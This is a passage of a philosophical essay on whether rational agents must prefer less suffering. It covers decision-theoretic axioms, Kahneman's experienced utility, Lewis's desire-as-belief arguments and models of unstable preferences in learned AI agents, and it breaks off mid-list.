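Premise 5 can also be stated formally. If h₁ is the surgeon's hedonic value and h₂ is the patient's, an egoistic surgeon's utility increases with h₁ but stays constant when only h₂ changes. The other-things-equal claim requires utility to increase with both.

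The total claim is that u = aH + b, where H is the total hedonic value of everyone affected, a is positive and b is any constant. The values of a and b don't affect preferences, so all agents that satisfy the claim rank every lottery the same way. The other-things-equal claim allows infinitely many different rankings.

### An agent that cares mostly about paperclips

The other-things-equal claim does not specify how much an agent must care about hedonic value. Suppose an agent's utility function is u = c + 0.01h, where c is the number of paperclips and h is hedonic value. For any fixed number of clips, the agent prefers the better experience. With no clips, for example, h = 10 has a utility of 0.1 and h = −10 a utility of −0.1. But the agent would cause almost 100 units of suffering to make one more clip. It therefore prefers 1,000 clips with h = −10, which have a utility of 1,000 − 0.1 =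 999.9, to no clips with h = 10, which have a utility of 0.1.

The agent would still satisfy the claim if we replaced 0.01 with 0.000001. So even if Pearce were right that a fully informed Clippy must prefer happiness to agony, other things being equal, Clippy might still cover the earth in paperclips.

The axioms rule out an agent that uses hedonic value only to break ties. Such an agent always prefers more clips, and considers h only when the clips are equal. It satisfies the other-things-equal claim but violates Continuity. It ranks no clips with h = 10 above no clips with h = −10, and ranks one clip with h = −10 above both. Continuity requires the agent to be indifferent between the middle outcome and some lottery over the best and the worst. But the agent prefers the lottery if it gives any chance of a clip, however small, and prefers the middle outcome if it gives none.

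An agent that satisfies both the axioms and the other-things-equal claim must therefore be willing to give up some chance of a clip for the sake of hedonic value. With u = c + 0.01h, it will give up any chance below 20 per cent of a single clip to change h from −10 to 10. If the weight on h is 0.000001 instead, it will give up only a chance below 0.002 per cent.

### Attitudes to risk

Agents that care about nothing except hedonic value can also disagree. Suppose an agent can have a certain 0 or an even chance of +10 or −10. It might value hedonic value in proportion to its amount, count losses double, or count gains double:

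| Utility function | Certain 0 | Even chance of +10 or −10 | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = h | 0 | (10 − 10)/2 = 0 | Indifferent |
| Losses doubled | 0 | (10 − 20)/2 = −5 | Certain 0 |
| Gains doubled | 0 | (20 − 10)/2 = 5 | Gamble |

All three functions increase in h, so the other-things-equal claim allows all three. If no other hedonic value is at stake, the total claim requires the agent to be indifferent.

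The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the same point with an umbrella. Staying dry without carrying one is the best outcome, carrying one is second, and getting wet is worst. If the chance of rain is 60 per cent and the utilities are 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has a utility of 5 and leaving it has an expected utility of 4. If the utilities are 8, 4 and 2, taking it has a utility of 4 and leaving it has an expected utility of 4.4. The outcomes are ranked the same way in both cases, but the rational choice changes.

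Someone who thinks preventing suffering is more urgent than creating happiness will want to count losses double. A defender of the total claim might reply that this policy wastes hedonic value in the long run. Suppose an agent is repeatedly offered a gamble with equal chances of gaining 10 units or losing 8. Each gamble is worth 1 unit on average, but an agent that counts losses double values it at (10 − 16)/2 = −3 and refuses. If it refused a thousand such gambles, it would forgo about a thousand units.

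This is a good reason to accept the thousand gambles as a package, but not to accept a single gamble that won't be repeated. Even an agent that counts losses double would accept the package if it applied its utility function to the total result. The argument also assumes that the agent should want as much hedonic value as possible, which an agent that cares more about suffering denies.

### Measuring hedonic value

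It may be hard to tell whether an agent counts losses double or thinks that a pain we have rated −10 is really −20. In the second case, the agent may be maximising total hedonic value. To distinguish the two cases, we have to measure h without relying on the agent's preferences between lotteries. If we used those preferences to construct the scale, u = h would be true by definition.

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a machine that continually recorded how much pleasure a person felt. The person's happiness over a period would be the area between the recorded curve and the zero line. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham*, worked out when this area would be a good measure of happiness. They distinguish experienced utility, which is hedonic value, from decision utility, which is the weight an outcome has in someone's choices.

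The first example is a patient with profound amnesia who has two toasters. One gives him a painful electric shock whenever he takes out his toast, but by the next morning he has forgotten the shock and is indifferent between the toasters. He isn't fully informed, so his indifference is not a counterexample to the claim about rational agents. But his choices, like the two violinists' preferences, don't reveal how the experiences feel.

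Kahneman and colleagues start from the hedonic value of each moment. They assume that we can tell which of two moments feels better and which moments feel neutral. They then propose three axioms about longer experiences:

1. Adding a neutral period doesn't change an experience's total value.
2. Making a moment feel better never lowers the total.
3. Replacing one part of an experience with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole.

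Given a technical continuity assumption, they prove that these axioms hold if and only if we can rank experiences by the integral over time of v(x), where x is the rating of each moment and v is a nondecreasing function with v(0) = 0.

The function v turns an ordering of moments into a scale with a fixed zero and an arbitrary unit by comparing intensity with duration. If one minute rated −8 is as bad as two minutes rated −5, then v(−8) = 2 × v(−5), even though 8 is not twice 5. A fourth axiom makes v unnecessary by requiring that the order of two experiences stay the same when we raise the ratings of both by the same amount for the same length of time. We can then add up the ratings themselves.

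This shows that hedonic value could be measured finely enough for the total claim, but someone still has to judge that one minute at −8 is as bad as two at −5. If the patient decides this by asking herself which she would rather go through, the scale depends on her preferences, though not on her preferences between lotteries.

The theory also can't be used to prove the claim about rational agents. Axiom 2 already excludes a judge who considers better feelings worse. A judge who considers all experiences equally good satisfies all three axioms with v = 0, which the proof sets aside as trivial. Kahneman and colleagues say that their analysis applies only where a separate value judgment has made experienced utility a relevant standard. Their theorem ranks experiences but not lotteries between them, so an agent could accept their measure and still weigh losses twice as heavily as gains.

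There is some evidence that people can report hedonic value consistently. In a study of colonoscopies, patients rated their discomfort every minute and later judged the whole procedure. For 53 other patients, an observer made the minute-by-minute ratings, and the average of the highest and final ratings correlated at 0.71 with the patients' own later judgments. This suggests that people use similar scales, but it doesn't establish a common unit. The surgeon could spare his patient −10 by accepting −4 himself. If a unit on her scale were worth only a third of a unit on his, her pain would count as about −3.3, and the total claim would no longer require him to accept the −4.

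People's memories of their experiences are less reliable. In another experiment, 32 people held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When the experimenters asked which trial they would rather repeat, 69 per cent chose the longer one. Kahneman and colleagues argue that this is because people remember an experience mainly by its worst moment and its end, and largely ignore how long it lasted.

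The best explanation for this apparent counterexample to the other-things-equal claim is that the participants chose from misleading memories, not that they saw the extra pain clearly and preferred it. A fully informed agent would therefore need better memories than theirs. The participants chose additional pain even though they had felt both experiences and most of them knew which had lasted longer, but people who compare descriptions of the two trials side by side almost always choose the shorter one.

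In *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, Mitrouchev (2023) raises several doubts about the measure. One is whether a single number can describe each moment. Somebody may enjoy eating chocolate while feeling sad, and it isn't obvious that we can learn from experience how to combine the two feelings. Kahneman called a single value a tolerable oversimplification. Another doubt is whether the zero point stays the same. A woman who becomes rich enough to eat caviar may enjoy tuna less. Kahneman and colleagues reply that what produces a neutral feeling can change while the feeling itself stays the same. This seems right about the tuna, since she can enjoy it less without any change in what it is like to feel neither good nor bad.

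Mitrouchev worries more about time. In Kahneman and colleagues' theory, only the amount of time spent at each level matters, so a week that starts in misery and ends in joy is as good as one that goes the other way. They can reply that the ratings already include any hope or dread people feel along the way. But someone might care about the order for its own sake. The total claim implies that this preference is irrational, but the other-things-equal claim does not, because we can include the order of events in r.

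Kahneman later became less confident that people want what he had tried to measure. In a 2018 interview, he said that people want to be satisfied with their lives, which depends on the story they remember. This preference may not be rational, but if people would keep it even with full information, a defender of the total claim has to say that most people are irrational about their own lives.

### When everything else is equal

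The other-things-equal claim applies only to pairs of outcomes that differ in h but share the same r. Outcomes A and B seem to be such a pair, but the patient's brain can hardly be in the same state in both. If r included every detail of her brain, h might never change while r stayed fixed, so the claim might never apply. We should therefore exclude from r whatever her pain consists in, which on Heathwood's theory includes her aversion to the sensation.

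Some combinations are impossible. For example, nobody can be happy in an outcome where everyone is dead. Savage's theory has a similar difficulty because it assumes that for every outcome there is an act that produces it whatever happens. This would require an act that made everyone happy even if a meteor had wiped out the human race. For the other-things-equal claim, it is enough to consider the possible combinations.

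A harder question is how finely to describe outcomes. In an exercise in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a man called Maurice prefers Rome to the mountains because the mountains frighten him, and staying at home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers the mountains to staying at home because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. These preferences seem to violate Transitivity. Maurice could answer that staying at home when he might have gone to the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home when he might have gone to Rome, since only the first is cowardly.

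This is a reasonable defence of Maurice, but anyone accused of inconsistency could invent a similar distinction, and the axioms would then rule nothing out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Broome responded to this worry in 1991 by requiring that, if an agent prefers one outcome to another, the two outcomes differ in some way that justifies the preference.

An agent that prefers outcome B could use Maurice's defence too, saying that A and B differ in r because only B contains an ordeal. If r could include facts like this, no two outcomes would differ only in hedonic value. Broome's constraint lets us ask whether the ordeal justifies preferring B. If by "ordeal" the agent means only that the patient suffers, and premise 3 is true, the ordeal justifies only a preference for A.

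The constraint therefore gives a defender of premise 3 an argument that no rational agent prefers B. But it doesn't exclude indifference, because it requires every preference to be justified and the agent may still lack a preference that would be justified. It implies that u never decreases when h increases, but allows u to stay the same. A follower of Hume will reject this argument. He could say that any difference the agent cares about justifies its preference, in which case the constraint excludes nothing, or that preferences don't need justification.

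### Pleasure that depends on what the agent wants

How much we enjoy something often depends on how much we wanted it, which complicates our treatment so far of hedonic value as something an agent can predict and then evaluate. When the Broncos scored the first touchdown in Super Bowl XXII, one man watching was thrilled and another became nervous, because they wanted different teams to win. Kusser and Spohn (1992), in *The Utility of Pleasure is a Pain for Decision Theory*, use this example to argue that decision theory can't deal with many ordinary pleasures.

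Decision theorists usually work out the utility of an option from the utilities of its consequences. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to have a baby and cares, among other things, about whether it will make her happy. To work out the utility of having a baby, she needs to know how likely it is to make her happy. But if that likelihood depends on how much she wants a baby, she needs to know the utility first.

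Kusser and Spohn suggest that the utility of such an option has to be in equilibrium with the satisfaction it would bring. If x is the agent's utility for an option A, and S is being satisfied by it, x has to solve the equation

x = i + U(S) × P(S | A, x) + U(not S) × P(not S | A, x),

where i is the value the agent gives A for its own sake, and the probabilities may change with x.

For example, suppose somebody is considering a new job that she doesn't value for its own sake. Being satisfied by it has a utility of 10, and not being satisfied has a utility of 0. If her utility for the job, x, is below 5, the chance that it will satisfy her is 0.2. Otherwise the chance is 0.8. The equation has two solutions, x = 2 and x = 8. If her present job has a utility of 6, she should keep it if x = 2 and take the new one if x = 8. If we swap the chances, so that the job is more likely to satisfy her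 when she doesn't much want it, the equation has no solution.

She might choose the solution that promises the most satisfaction, which is 8. Kusser and Spohn doubt that people could often do this. Someone who has never free climbed has little idea how satisfying it would be, and even less idea how satisfying it would be if she really wanted it. People also can't usually adopt a desire at will. Kusser and Spohn use the equation instead to test desires that people already have. If somebody finds that getting what she wants no longer satisfies her, her desires are out of equilibrium, and it is rational for them to change.

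This test lets us criticise some preferences that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. But it applies to hedonic value only if the agent already cares about being satisfied. For an agent that doesn't care, such as the stamp collector, U(S) and U(not S) are both 0, so the equation becomes x = i and any value of i passes the test.

The circle also affects the three claims differently. The other-things-equal claim concerns outcomes in which h is fixed, so an agent can rank (10, r) above (−10, r) without knowing how it would bring either about. The total claim covers every option open to the agent, including those whose expected hedonic value depends on how much the agent wants them. If an option has two equilibria, the total claim may not imply a unique ranking. This problem is most serious for the agent's own pleasures, since other people's enjoyment usually depends on their own desires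 rather than the agent's.

Kusser and Spohn trace their argument to the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler. He argued that people enjoy things because they have particular desires for them, and that a person whose only desire was to be happy would have nothing to pursue. Butler made an exception for avoiding pain. The patient's agony when her anaesthetic fails doesn't depend on how much anyone wanted the operation, so the surgeon can compare A with B without circular reasoning.

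## Whether preferences can follow beliefs about what is good

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't guarantee premise 4, so a defender might add an axiom requiring an agent's preferences to match its beliefs about what is good. But David Lewis proved that one simple axiom of this kind conflicts with the rest of decision theory.

### The desire-as-belief thesis

*Desire as Belief* (1988), Lewis's first paper on the subject, begins with a case that an opponent of Hume might use. A philosophy department must choose between two candidates, Meane and Neiss. Neiss is your old friend, sensible and fair-minded. Meane is the opposite, but a slightly better philosopher. You vote for Meane because you believe that appointing Meane would be good, all things considered. Your belief seems to have moved you to act against your desire.

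Lewis, defending Hume, answered that you also desire to hire the best candidate. This desire is cold, since you feel no enthusiasm about satisfying it, but cold desires can motivate people too. The sequel, *Desire as Belief II* (1996), connects cold desires with Hume's calm passions and proposes using the word "desire" for passions of every kind.

An opponent could reply that your cold desire is nothing more than your belief that the appointment would be good. Lewis turned this idea into an exact thesis, on which a rational agent desires something precisely as much as it believes that thing to be good. If A is any proposition, V(A) is how much the agent desires A, and C is its credence, or degree of belief, then

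V(A) = C(A is good).

Credences lie between 0 and 1, so we have to measure desires on the same scale. The thesis also treats goodness as all or nothing.

The thesis uses credences because agents are often unsure what is good. Collins (1996), in *Supposition and Choice*, considers a version on which an agent desires A to degree x if and only if it is certain that A is good to degree x. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that A is good to degree 0.9 and to degree 0.1. It should presumably desire A to degree 0.5, but it is certain that A is not good to degree 0.5. This version would therefore forbid any uncertainty about goodness, which is absurd.

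### Jeffrey's desirability

Lewis also needed a theory of how much an agent desires A when it doesn't know what else will be true. He used the theory of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, on which the desirability of A is an average over the different ways in which A might be true:

V(A) = Σ V(A and S) × C(S | A).

The sum runs over a list of possibilities S, exactly one of which is true, and C(S | A) is the agent's credence in S given A.

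For example, suppose our surgeon considers the proposition that his patient receives a new anaesthetic. He gives this a value of 1 if the drug works and 0 if it fails. If he thinks the drug, once given, has a 0.7 chance of working, the proposition's desirability is (0.7 × 1) + (0.3 × 0) = 0.7. We can think of this number as how much he would welcome the news that she had received the drug.

Possibilities in which she doesn't receive the drug have no effect on this number, but they can affect his credence that the drug is good for her. Lewis's proof depends on this difference.

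### Lewis's proof

Lewis came to think that his 1988 proof was needlessly complicated. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, set out the simpler proof he gave in 1996, which goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that a rational agent satisfies the thesis, and will go on satisfying it whatever it learns.
2. If the agent learns that A is true, its desire for A must then equal its new credence that A is good, which is C(A is good | A).
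3. But learning A doesn't change how much the agent desires A, because V(A) already took A to be true.
4. So C(A is good) = C(A is good | A). In other words, whether A is true must have no bearing, for the agent, on whether A is good.
5. The agent can learn something that makes these two credences differ, and it then violates the thesis.

Suppose the surgeon doesn't know whether his patient has had the drug, or whether it is good for her to have it. He thinks all four combinations equally likely:

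| | Good for her | Not good for her |
|---|---|---|
| She has had the drug | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| She hasn't had the drug | 1/4 | 1/4 |

His credence that the drug is good for her is 1/2, and his credence given that she has had it is also 1/2 (1/4 ÷ 1/2). So far he can satisfy the thesis by desiring to degree 1/2 that she has had the drug.

Suppose the pharmacy puts a red sticker on a patient's chart if she has had the drug, if it would be good for her, or both. The surgeon sees a sticker, which rules out the combination in which she has not had the drug and it would not be good for her. The other three combinations now each have a probability of 1/3, so his credence that the drug is good for her rises to 2/3. But his credence that it is good for her given that she has had it is still 1/2 (1/3 ÷ 2/3), because the sticker rules out no possibility in which she has had it. His desire therefore stays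 at 1/2, whereas the thesis requires it to be 2/3.

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, suppose instead that the surgeon learns that the two propositions are not both true. His credence that the drug is good would then fall to 1/3, and his credence that it is good given that she has had it would fall to 0. Since the gap can be large and go in either direction, Hájek and Pettit conclude that requiring desires only to roughly match credences, or to be proportional to them, doesn't help.

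Step 3 is the most disputed. Stefánsson and Bradley (2016) argue in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* that it is false in the standard form of Jeffrey's theory, where something already certain has a desirability of 0 because it isn't news. For example, if you are almost sure you will survive the day, you won't be excited to hear it, though you would be devastated to hear that you won't.

This is right about news, but Stefánsson and Bradley accept that the change comes from how we scale the numbers, and that the agent need not change its mind about which possibilities are better. The surgeon's problem remains if we use a less common scale that keeps the values of fully described possibilities fixed and lets the desirability of a certainty vary.

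### Degrees of goodness

Stefánsson and Bradley have another objection to the thesis, which doesn't depend on step 3. Suppose your friends Ann and Bob fall overboard and will both drown unless someone saves them. You are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, with a credence of, say, 0.9. If both drowning has a value of 0, saving both seems about twice as desirable as saving only Ann. The thesis would then require a credence of about 1.8 that saving both would be good, but no credence can be greater than 1.

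Hedonic value raises the same problem. The surgeon may be certain that pains of −4 and −10 are both bad, but he should mind the second more. A rule that treats goodness as all or nothing can't represent this difference.

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposed instead that a rational agent desires A as much as the goodness it expects if A is true:

V(A) = Σ g × C(the world is good to degree g | A).

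If the new drug leaves the patient at 0 with probability 0.7 and at −10 otherwise, and nothing else matters, its desirability is (0.7 × 0) + (0.3 × −10) = −3. Both sides of the equation depend only on possibilities in which she has had the drug, so seeing a sticker can't make them unequal.

Broome gives up the idea that an agent's desire for A equals its credence in some single proposition, such as "A is good". The rule he keeps is consistent with decision theory but much less controversial. Stefánsson and Bradley show that it follows from Jeffrey's formula once we sort the possibilities by how good they are. Broome thought that followers of Hume could accept it, because they could say that an agent's desires determine how good a world is. A stamp collector who measured the goodness of worlds in stamps would satisfy the rule. To get premise 4 from Broome's rule, we have to add that goodness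 doesn't depend on what the agent already wants.

### Valuing choices instead of news

Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek, among others, have considered replacing Jeffrey's theory with causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it would bring about rather than by what it is evidence for. Collins explains how this can rescue the desire-as-belief thesis. Jeffrey's method takes account of a proposition A by discarding every possibility in which A is false. The causal method, which Collins calls imaging, moves the probability of each of those possibilities to the most similar possibility in which A is true.

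After the surgeon sees the sticker, one of his three remaining possibilities is that the patient hasn't had the drug but it would be good for her. The most similar possibility in which she has had it is presumably one in which it is good for her. Imaging therefore moves the first possibility's 1/3 credence to the second, which already has 1/3. The value of her having the drug is now 2/3, which equals his credence that it is good for her, as the thesis requires.

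We would also expect this of someone deciding whether to give the drug. He would learn from a sticker on an untreated patient's chart that she needs the drug.

The reply gives up the idea that how much an agent desires something is how much they would welcome the news of it. Lewis helped found causal decision theory, but he thought it measures whether actions are worth choosing, not whether people desire them. Suppose an action would serve your ends but would also be evidence that you are destined for some dreadful misfortune. Lewis thought you should perform it, since your destiny is outside your control, but that you don't desire to. Collins doubts that the ordinary idea of desire is precise enough to support Lewis's view.

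Collins's reply seems good enough for the claim about hedonic value. Premise 4 is about an agent's preferences, which explain its choices, so the agent's feelings about news don't matter. But Ann and Bob are still a problem, as Stefánsson and Bradley point out, because the causal version also treats goodness as all or nothing.

### Letting "good" depend on the agent

Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proof but point out that it assumes "A is good" is the same proposition before and after the agent learns something. If the proposition changes with the agent's state of mind, its probability may change in just the way needed to match the agent's desire for A. G. E. Moore described one such view, on which someone who calls a thing good means that he approves of it.

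Lewis considered this move too easy, because it gives us no reason to think that the proposition is about objective goodness. The move also seems to prevent people from disagreeing. If the surgeon calls the drug good and a colleague denies it, each is only reporting his own attitude. Hájek and Pettit reply that the two doctors may still have something to discuss if both assume their minds are similar, since a difference in attitude would then suggest that one of them had gone wrong.

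But the claim about hedonic value covers every rational agent, including some whose minds are nothing like ours. If "good" means "approved of by me", a stamp collector tells the truth when it denies that relief from agony is good, and its preferences match its beliefs. Hájek and Pettit suggest that their own reply may be consistent with the spirit of Hume's view.

They also discuss a version that suits the claim better. A utilitarian may hold that happiness is good whatever anyone thinks, but that the right action depends on the agent's beliefs, because it is the one with the greatest expected happiness according to the agent's own credences.

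### Separating facts from values

Bradley and List keep both the thesis and step 3, and restrict what the agent can learn. They describe each possibility as a pair, with one part covering all the ordinary facts and the other everything about what is good. The probability of the pair is the product of the probabilities of its parts. The surgeon's original table has this form, since each 1/4 is 1/2 × 1/2. If he learns only ordinary facts, his credences about goodness never change, and he can go on satisfying the thesis. The sticker gives him information about facts and values together, so it is not a counterexample.

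Bradley and List give up the thesis for propositions about value, as well as any correlation between facts and values. They argue that step 3 isn't plausible anyway when there are such correlations. For example, someone who is bad at the 100 metres but good at the high jump may hope that the high jump is a better measure of an athlete. If she learned that she would run the 100 metres well, she might hope that the 100 metres is the better measure.

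Their model shows that the thesis isn't always contradictory. But it doesn't suit a defender of hedonic value who agrees with Kahane that Mary learns from her burn that pain is bad, because the model doesn't allow a fact about her experience to change her credence about what is good. Such a defender must instead give up step 3 or adopt a different rule, such as Broome's.

### What full information changes

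*Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference* (Arló-Costa, Collins and Levi, 1995) simplified Lewis's result. As Collins restates it, an agent that satisfies the thesis must be either indifferent or opinionated, meaning that it has no relevant uncertainty left. If the surgeon is certain that the drug is good for his patient, both combinations in the right-hand column of his table have a probability of 0. His credence that the drug is good is then 1 whether or not she has had it, so the sticker can't change that credence.

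This seems to help the claim about hedonic value, since its agent is fully informed, but the proof can still apply to someone who knows how every experience feels. Suppose the surgeon is certain that a painless operation is good and a painful one isn't, but thinks the new drug has only an even chance of working. Giving the drug then has a desirability of 1/2, so the thesis requires him to have a credence of 1/2 that giving it is good. He is again uncertain about goodness because he doesn't know what will happen, and a sticker could cause the same trouble as before.

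The other-things-equal claim avoids this difficulty because it compares two fully described outcomes, and the surgeon can be certain which is better. The total claim covers choices under risk, but it requires only Broome's rule, with total hedonic value as the measure of goodness. An agent that is unsure whether hedonic value matters can also follow Broome's rule, as long as it has a common scale for the views it considers.

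Lewis's proof is therefore a good objection to one formula, but not to premise 4 in general. It doesn't support premise 4 either. The theorem implies that agents who satisfy the thesis are opinionated or indifferent, but it doesn't imply that opinionated agents satisfy the thesis. Hume's man, for example, has no doubt about which of his goods is greater, yet he prefers the lesser.

Some philosophers connect desires to beliefs more closely than a rule of rationality would. Alex Gregory holds that desires are beliefs about reasons, which would make premise 4 very hard to deny. In *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, McCormack (2023) objects that Gregory overestimates how sensitive desires are to evidence, and prefers the view that a desire is more like a perception in which something appears valuable. On that view, something could presumably still appear valuable to an agent who judges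 that it isn't, just as an optical illusion persists after we recognize it, so premise 4 would still need an argument.

### Desires that every rational agent must have

In 1996, Lewis also considered a thesis he called desire by necessity, which his proof leaves standing. On this thesis, there is something that every rational agent necessarily desires. If we call it G, then for every such agent

V(A) = C(G | A).

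Suppose G is the proposition that the patient feels no pain. If the surgeon thinks the drug has a 0.7 chance of preventing pain, he must desire to degree 0.7 that she receives it. Lewis accepted that this requirement would contradict Hume, but thought it was the wrong way to contradict him, because the agent's desire for G would not come from a belief that G is good.

In an example that Stefánsson and Bradley quote from his 1988 paper, Lewis asked how good it would be if pain were the only good thing and everyone were about to be in excruciating pain for ever. He answered that it would be good, though he gave the case hardly any credence. An agent whose desires follow its beliefs about goodness will want pain if it becomes convinced that pain is good. Lee's hedonic invert, who concludes from his own agony that pain is good, would satisfy the desire-as-belief thesis by choosing more agony.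 But if every rational agent necessarily desired pleasure and the absence of pain, the invert's choice would be irrational whatever he believed.

Decision theory is compatible with the view that every rational agent must desire pleasure. If we replace G with degrees of hedonic value, the formula becomes Broome's rule with hedonic value as goodness, and an agent that follows it maximises expected hedonic value. But G could equally be the proposition that the agent owns ten stamps, so the formula doesn't single out pleasure. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the “Desire by Necessity” thesis*, treats Lewis's thesis and Broome's as the same, and proves that this thesis is compatible with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases. Consistency with Jeffrey's theory may therefore not be enough to make the thesis acceptable.

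Heathwood's attitude theory doesn't settle the matter, since it guarantees only desires about one's own present sensations. Pleasure is more plausible than stamps as something every rational agent must desire, because practically everyone wants it for its own sake. But a follower of Hume can attribute this to human nature and add that there may be nothing every rational agent must desire.

Premises 3, 4 and 5 are meant to fill this gap. If they are true, they establish a kind of necessary desire, but only in informed agents, and the desire depends on what those agents know. If instead all rational agents desire pleasure, informed or not, then knowledge isn't needed to produce the desire. It would only help agents find out which outcomes contain pleasure.

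### Properties that motivate the agent

In 2013, Franz Dietrich and Christian List proposed a model that explains preferences without using beliefs about goodness. Each option has various properties, and at any given time only some of these properties motivate the agent. The model has two main conditions:

1. If two options have exactly the same motivating properties, the agent is indifferent between them.
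2. If more properties begin to motivate the agent, but neither of two options has any of them, the agent ranks those two options as it did before.

Dietrich and List proved that, given some technical assumptions, an agent meets these conditions if and only if a single ranking of combinations of properties determines all its preferences. When the agent's motivation changes, it compares options by different properties, but the ranking of combinations stays the same.

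Recall the surgeon who can give his patient a painless operation only by breaking a promise. Suppose his ranking places painlessness above promise-keeping, and each of them above having neither property. His preference then depends on what motivates him:

| Motivating properties | Painless operation | Painful operation | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painlessness | Painless | None | Painless operation |
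| Promise-keeping | None | Promise kept | Painful operation |
| Both | Painless | Promise kept | Painless operation |
| Number of stamps | None | None | Indifferent |

In the second and fourth rows, the surgeon may know that one operation is painless, and may even remember what such pain is like, but painlessness doesn't enter into his comparison. The model can also describe someone who is changed by acquaintance with pain. If painlessness begins to motivate Mary after her burn, she may come to prefer the painless operation even though her ranking of combinations is the same as before.

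The other-things-equal claim adds two requirements to this model. How an experience feels must be among the properties that motivate every fully informed rational agent, and the agent must rank better feelings above worse ones. The stamp collector isn't motivated by how experiences feel, while the reversed agent is, but prefers those that feel worse. Both agents meet Dietrich and List's conditions, so a defender of the claim has to argue that their motivations or rankings are irrational.

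## What the claim requires of an agent with unstable preferences

Most of the agents considered so far have had settled preferences, even if perverse ones. A learned agent, whose dispositions to choose come from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote, may not have settled preferences. If it picks outcome A on Monday and outcome B on Tuesday, it is hard to say which it prefers, and therefore whether it satisfies the other-things-equal claim.

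### Four kinds of instability

Suppose a machine has learned to choose anaesthetics. We repeatedly ask it to choose between A, in which the patient feels nothing, and B, in which she feels the whole operation. Its preferences could be unstable in four ways that people often confuse.

The agent might make noisy choices, giving different answers to the same question in the same circumstances. Language models often do this because they learn a probability for each possible next word, and the software that runs them usually picks words at random according to those probabilities. Suppose nine out of ten people whose writing a model learned from would choose A. A perfect imitation of the group would choose A nine times out of ten, even if each person always gave the same answer.

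The machine's choices might instead depend on wording or context. It might choose A when the question mentions agony, but B when it describes the same pain as incomplete sedation. Training rewards a machine for correct answers, whatever cues it uses to find them. If the first option was usually correct during training, the machine may learn to favour first options.

An AI system's preferences might also drift over time. Developers often train a system further, which adjusts the internal numbers that produced its earlier choices. A system that learns to work faster may come to give less weight to pain without anyone intending it. Preferences can also drift during a long task, as the system's earlier outputs build up in the text it is responding to.

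Incomplete preferences are harder to detect, because the machine has to choose something. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives the example of someone who can't compare an apple with an orange, so she neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. Philosophers call this a preferential gap, and we can test for it by making one option slightly better. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gets an extra dollar, but adding a dollar to a Fabergé egg probably won't settle the choice for someone who can't decide between it and a long-lost wedding album. Training may leave a gap like this if it rewards a machine for relieving pain in some tasks and for keeping promises in others, but never makes it weigh one against the other.

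We should expect some instability in the preferences of any agent that develops gradually. niplav (2023) points out that agents may start as collections of simpler agents, and may later revise their picture of the world and bargain internally. Their preferences may be inconsistent before or during this process.

The four conditions need different tests. Repeating a question reveals noise, but a machine that chooses B only under one wording could give the same answer every time if the wording stays the same. Noise can also be a symptom of indecision. Evren (2012) notes in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* that undecided people may choose partly at random, which may make their choices look intransitive.

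### A set of utility functions

An agent with a preferential gap violates Completeness, so no single utility function describes it. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) proved in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* that if the agent's preferences satisfy the other standard axioms, a set of utility functions can describe them. The agent ranks one lottery at least as high as another if and only if every function in the set gives the first at least as high an expected utility. Evren compares such an agent to a group of people who rank one option above another only when none of them disagrees.

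Suppose the set contains h + c, h − c and 3h, where h is the patient's hedonic value and c is the number of paperclips. In outcome X, the patient feels nothing and there are no paperclips. In Y, she feels pain with a hedonic value of −3 and there are five paperclips. In Z, she feels pain with a hedonic value of −1 and there are no paperclips.

| Utility function | X: h = 0, c = 0 | Y: h = −3, c = 5 | Z: h = −1, c = 0 |
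|---|---|---|---|
| h + c | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| h − c | 0 | −8 | −1 |
| 3h | 0 | −9 | −3 |

The agent prefers X to Z because X has a higher utility on every function. It has a gap between X and Y because Y is higher on h + c and X is higher on the other two. If we raise X's h from 0 to 1, the gap remains, because Y is still ahead on h + c, by 2 to 1. This agent prefers one outcome to another only if the first outcome's advantage in hedonic value is at least as large as the difference in clips.

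The agent satisfies the other-things-equal claim, because all three functions increase in h. That claim allows gaps between outcomes that also differ in other ways. The total claim allows no gaps, because it requires every function in the set to have the form aH + b, with a positive, and all such functions rank lotteries the same way.

Requiring every function to increase in h is slightly too strict for this kind of set. Evren points out that the set may contain a function that gives two options the same value even though the agent strictly prefers one of them. Suppose we add the function c, which counts only clips. The agent still prefers X to Z, since X scores higher on three functions and the same on the fourth. The exact condition is that no function decreases in h and that, for any two outcomes differing only in h, at least one function is higher for the better experience.

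*A strict expected multi-utility theorem* (Gorno, 2017) strengthens the result so that every function in the set respects the agent's strict preferences. Every function must then strictly increase in h. In our example, we could replace c with the infinite sequence 0.1h + c, 0.01h + c, 0.001h + c and so on, without changing the agent's preferences.

If we add −h + c to the set, the agent no longer satisfies the claim. It now has a gap between X and Z, and between A and B, though it still doesn't prefer Z to X. Since a gap isn't indifference, an agent with gaps between all outcomes would satisfy the non-indifference claim as we originally worded it. A defender of that claim should therefore require a preference between at least two outcomes that differ in hedonic value.

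### Utility functions drawn at random

A set of functions suits an agent that is undecided. For an agent that changes its mind from one choice to the next, a better model is the one that Gul and Pesendorfer (2006), in *Random expected utility*, studied. The agent draws a utility function at random each time it chooses, and picks the option with the highest expected utility on that function. They proved that an agent's choices fit this model if and only if they meet four conditions:

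1. Adding further options never makes an existing option more likely to be chosen.
2. The agent has no chance of picking a lottery that merely mixes other lotteries on offer.
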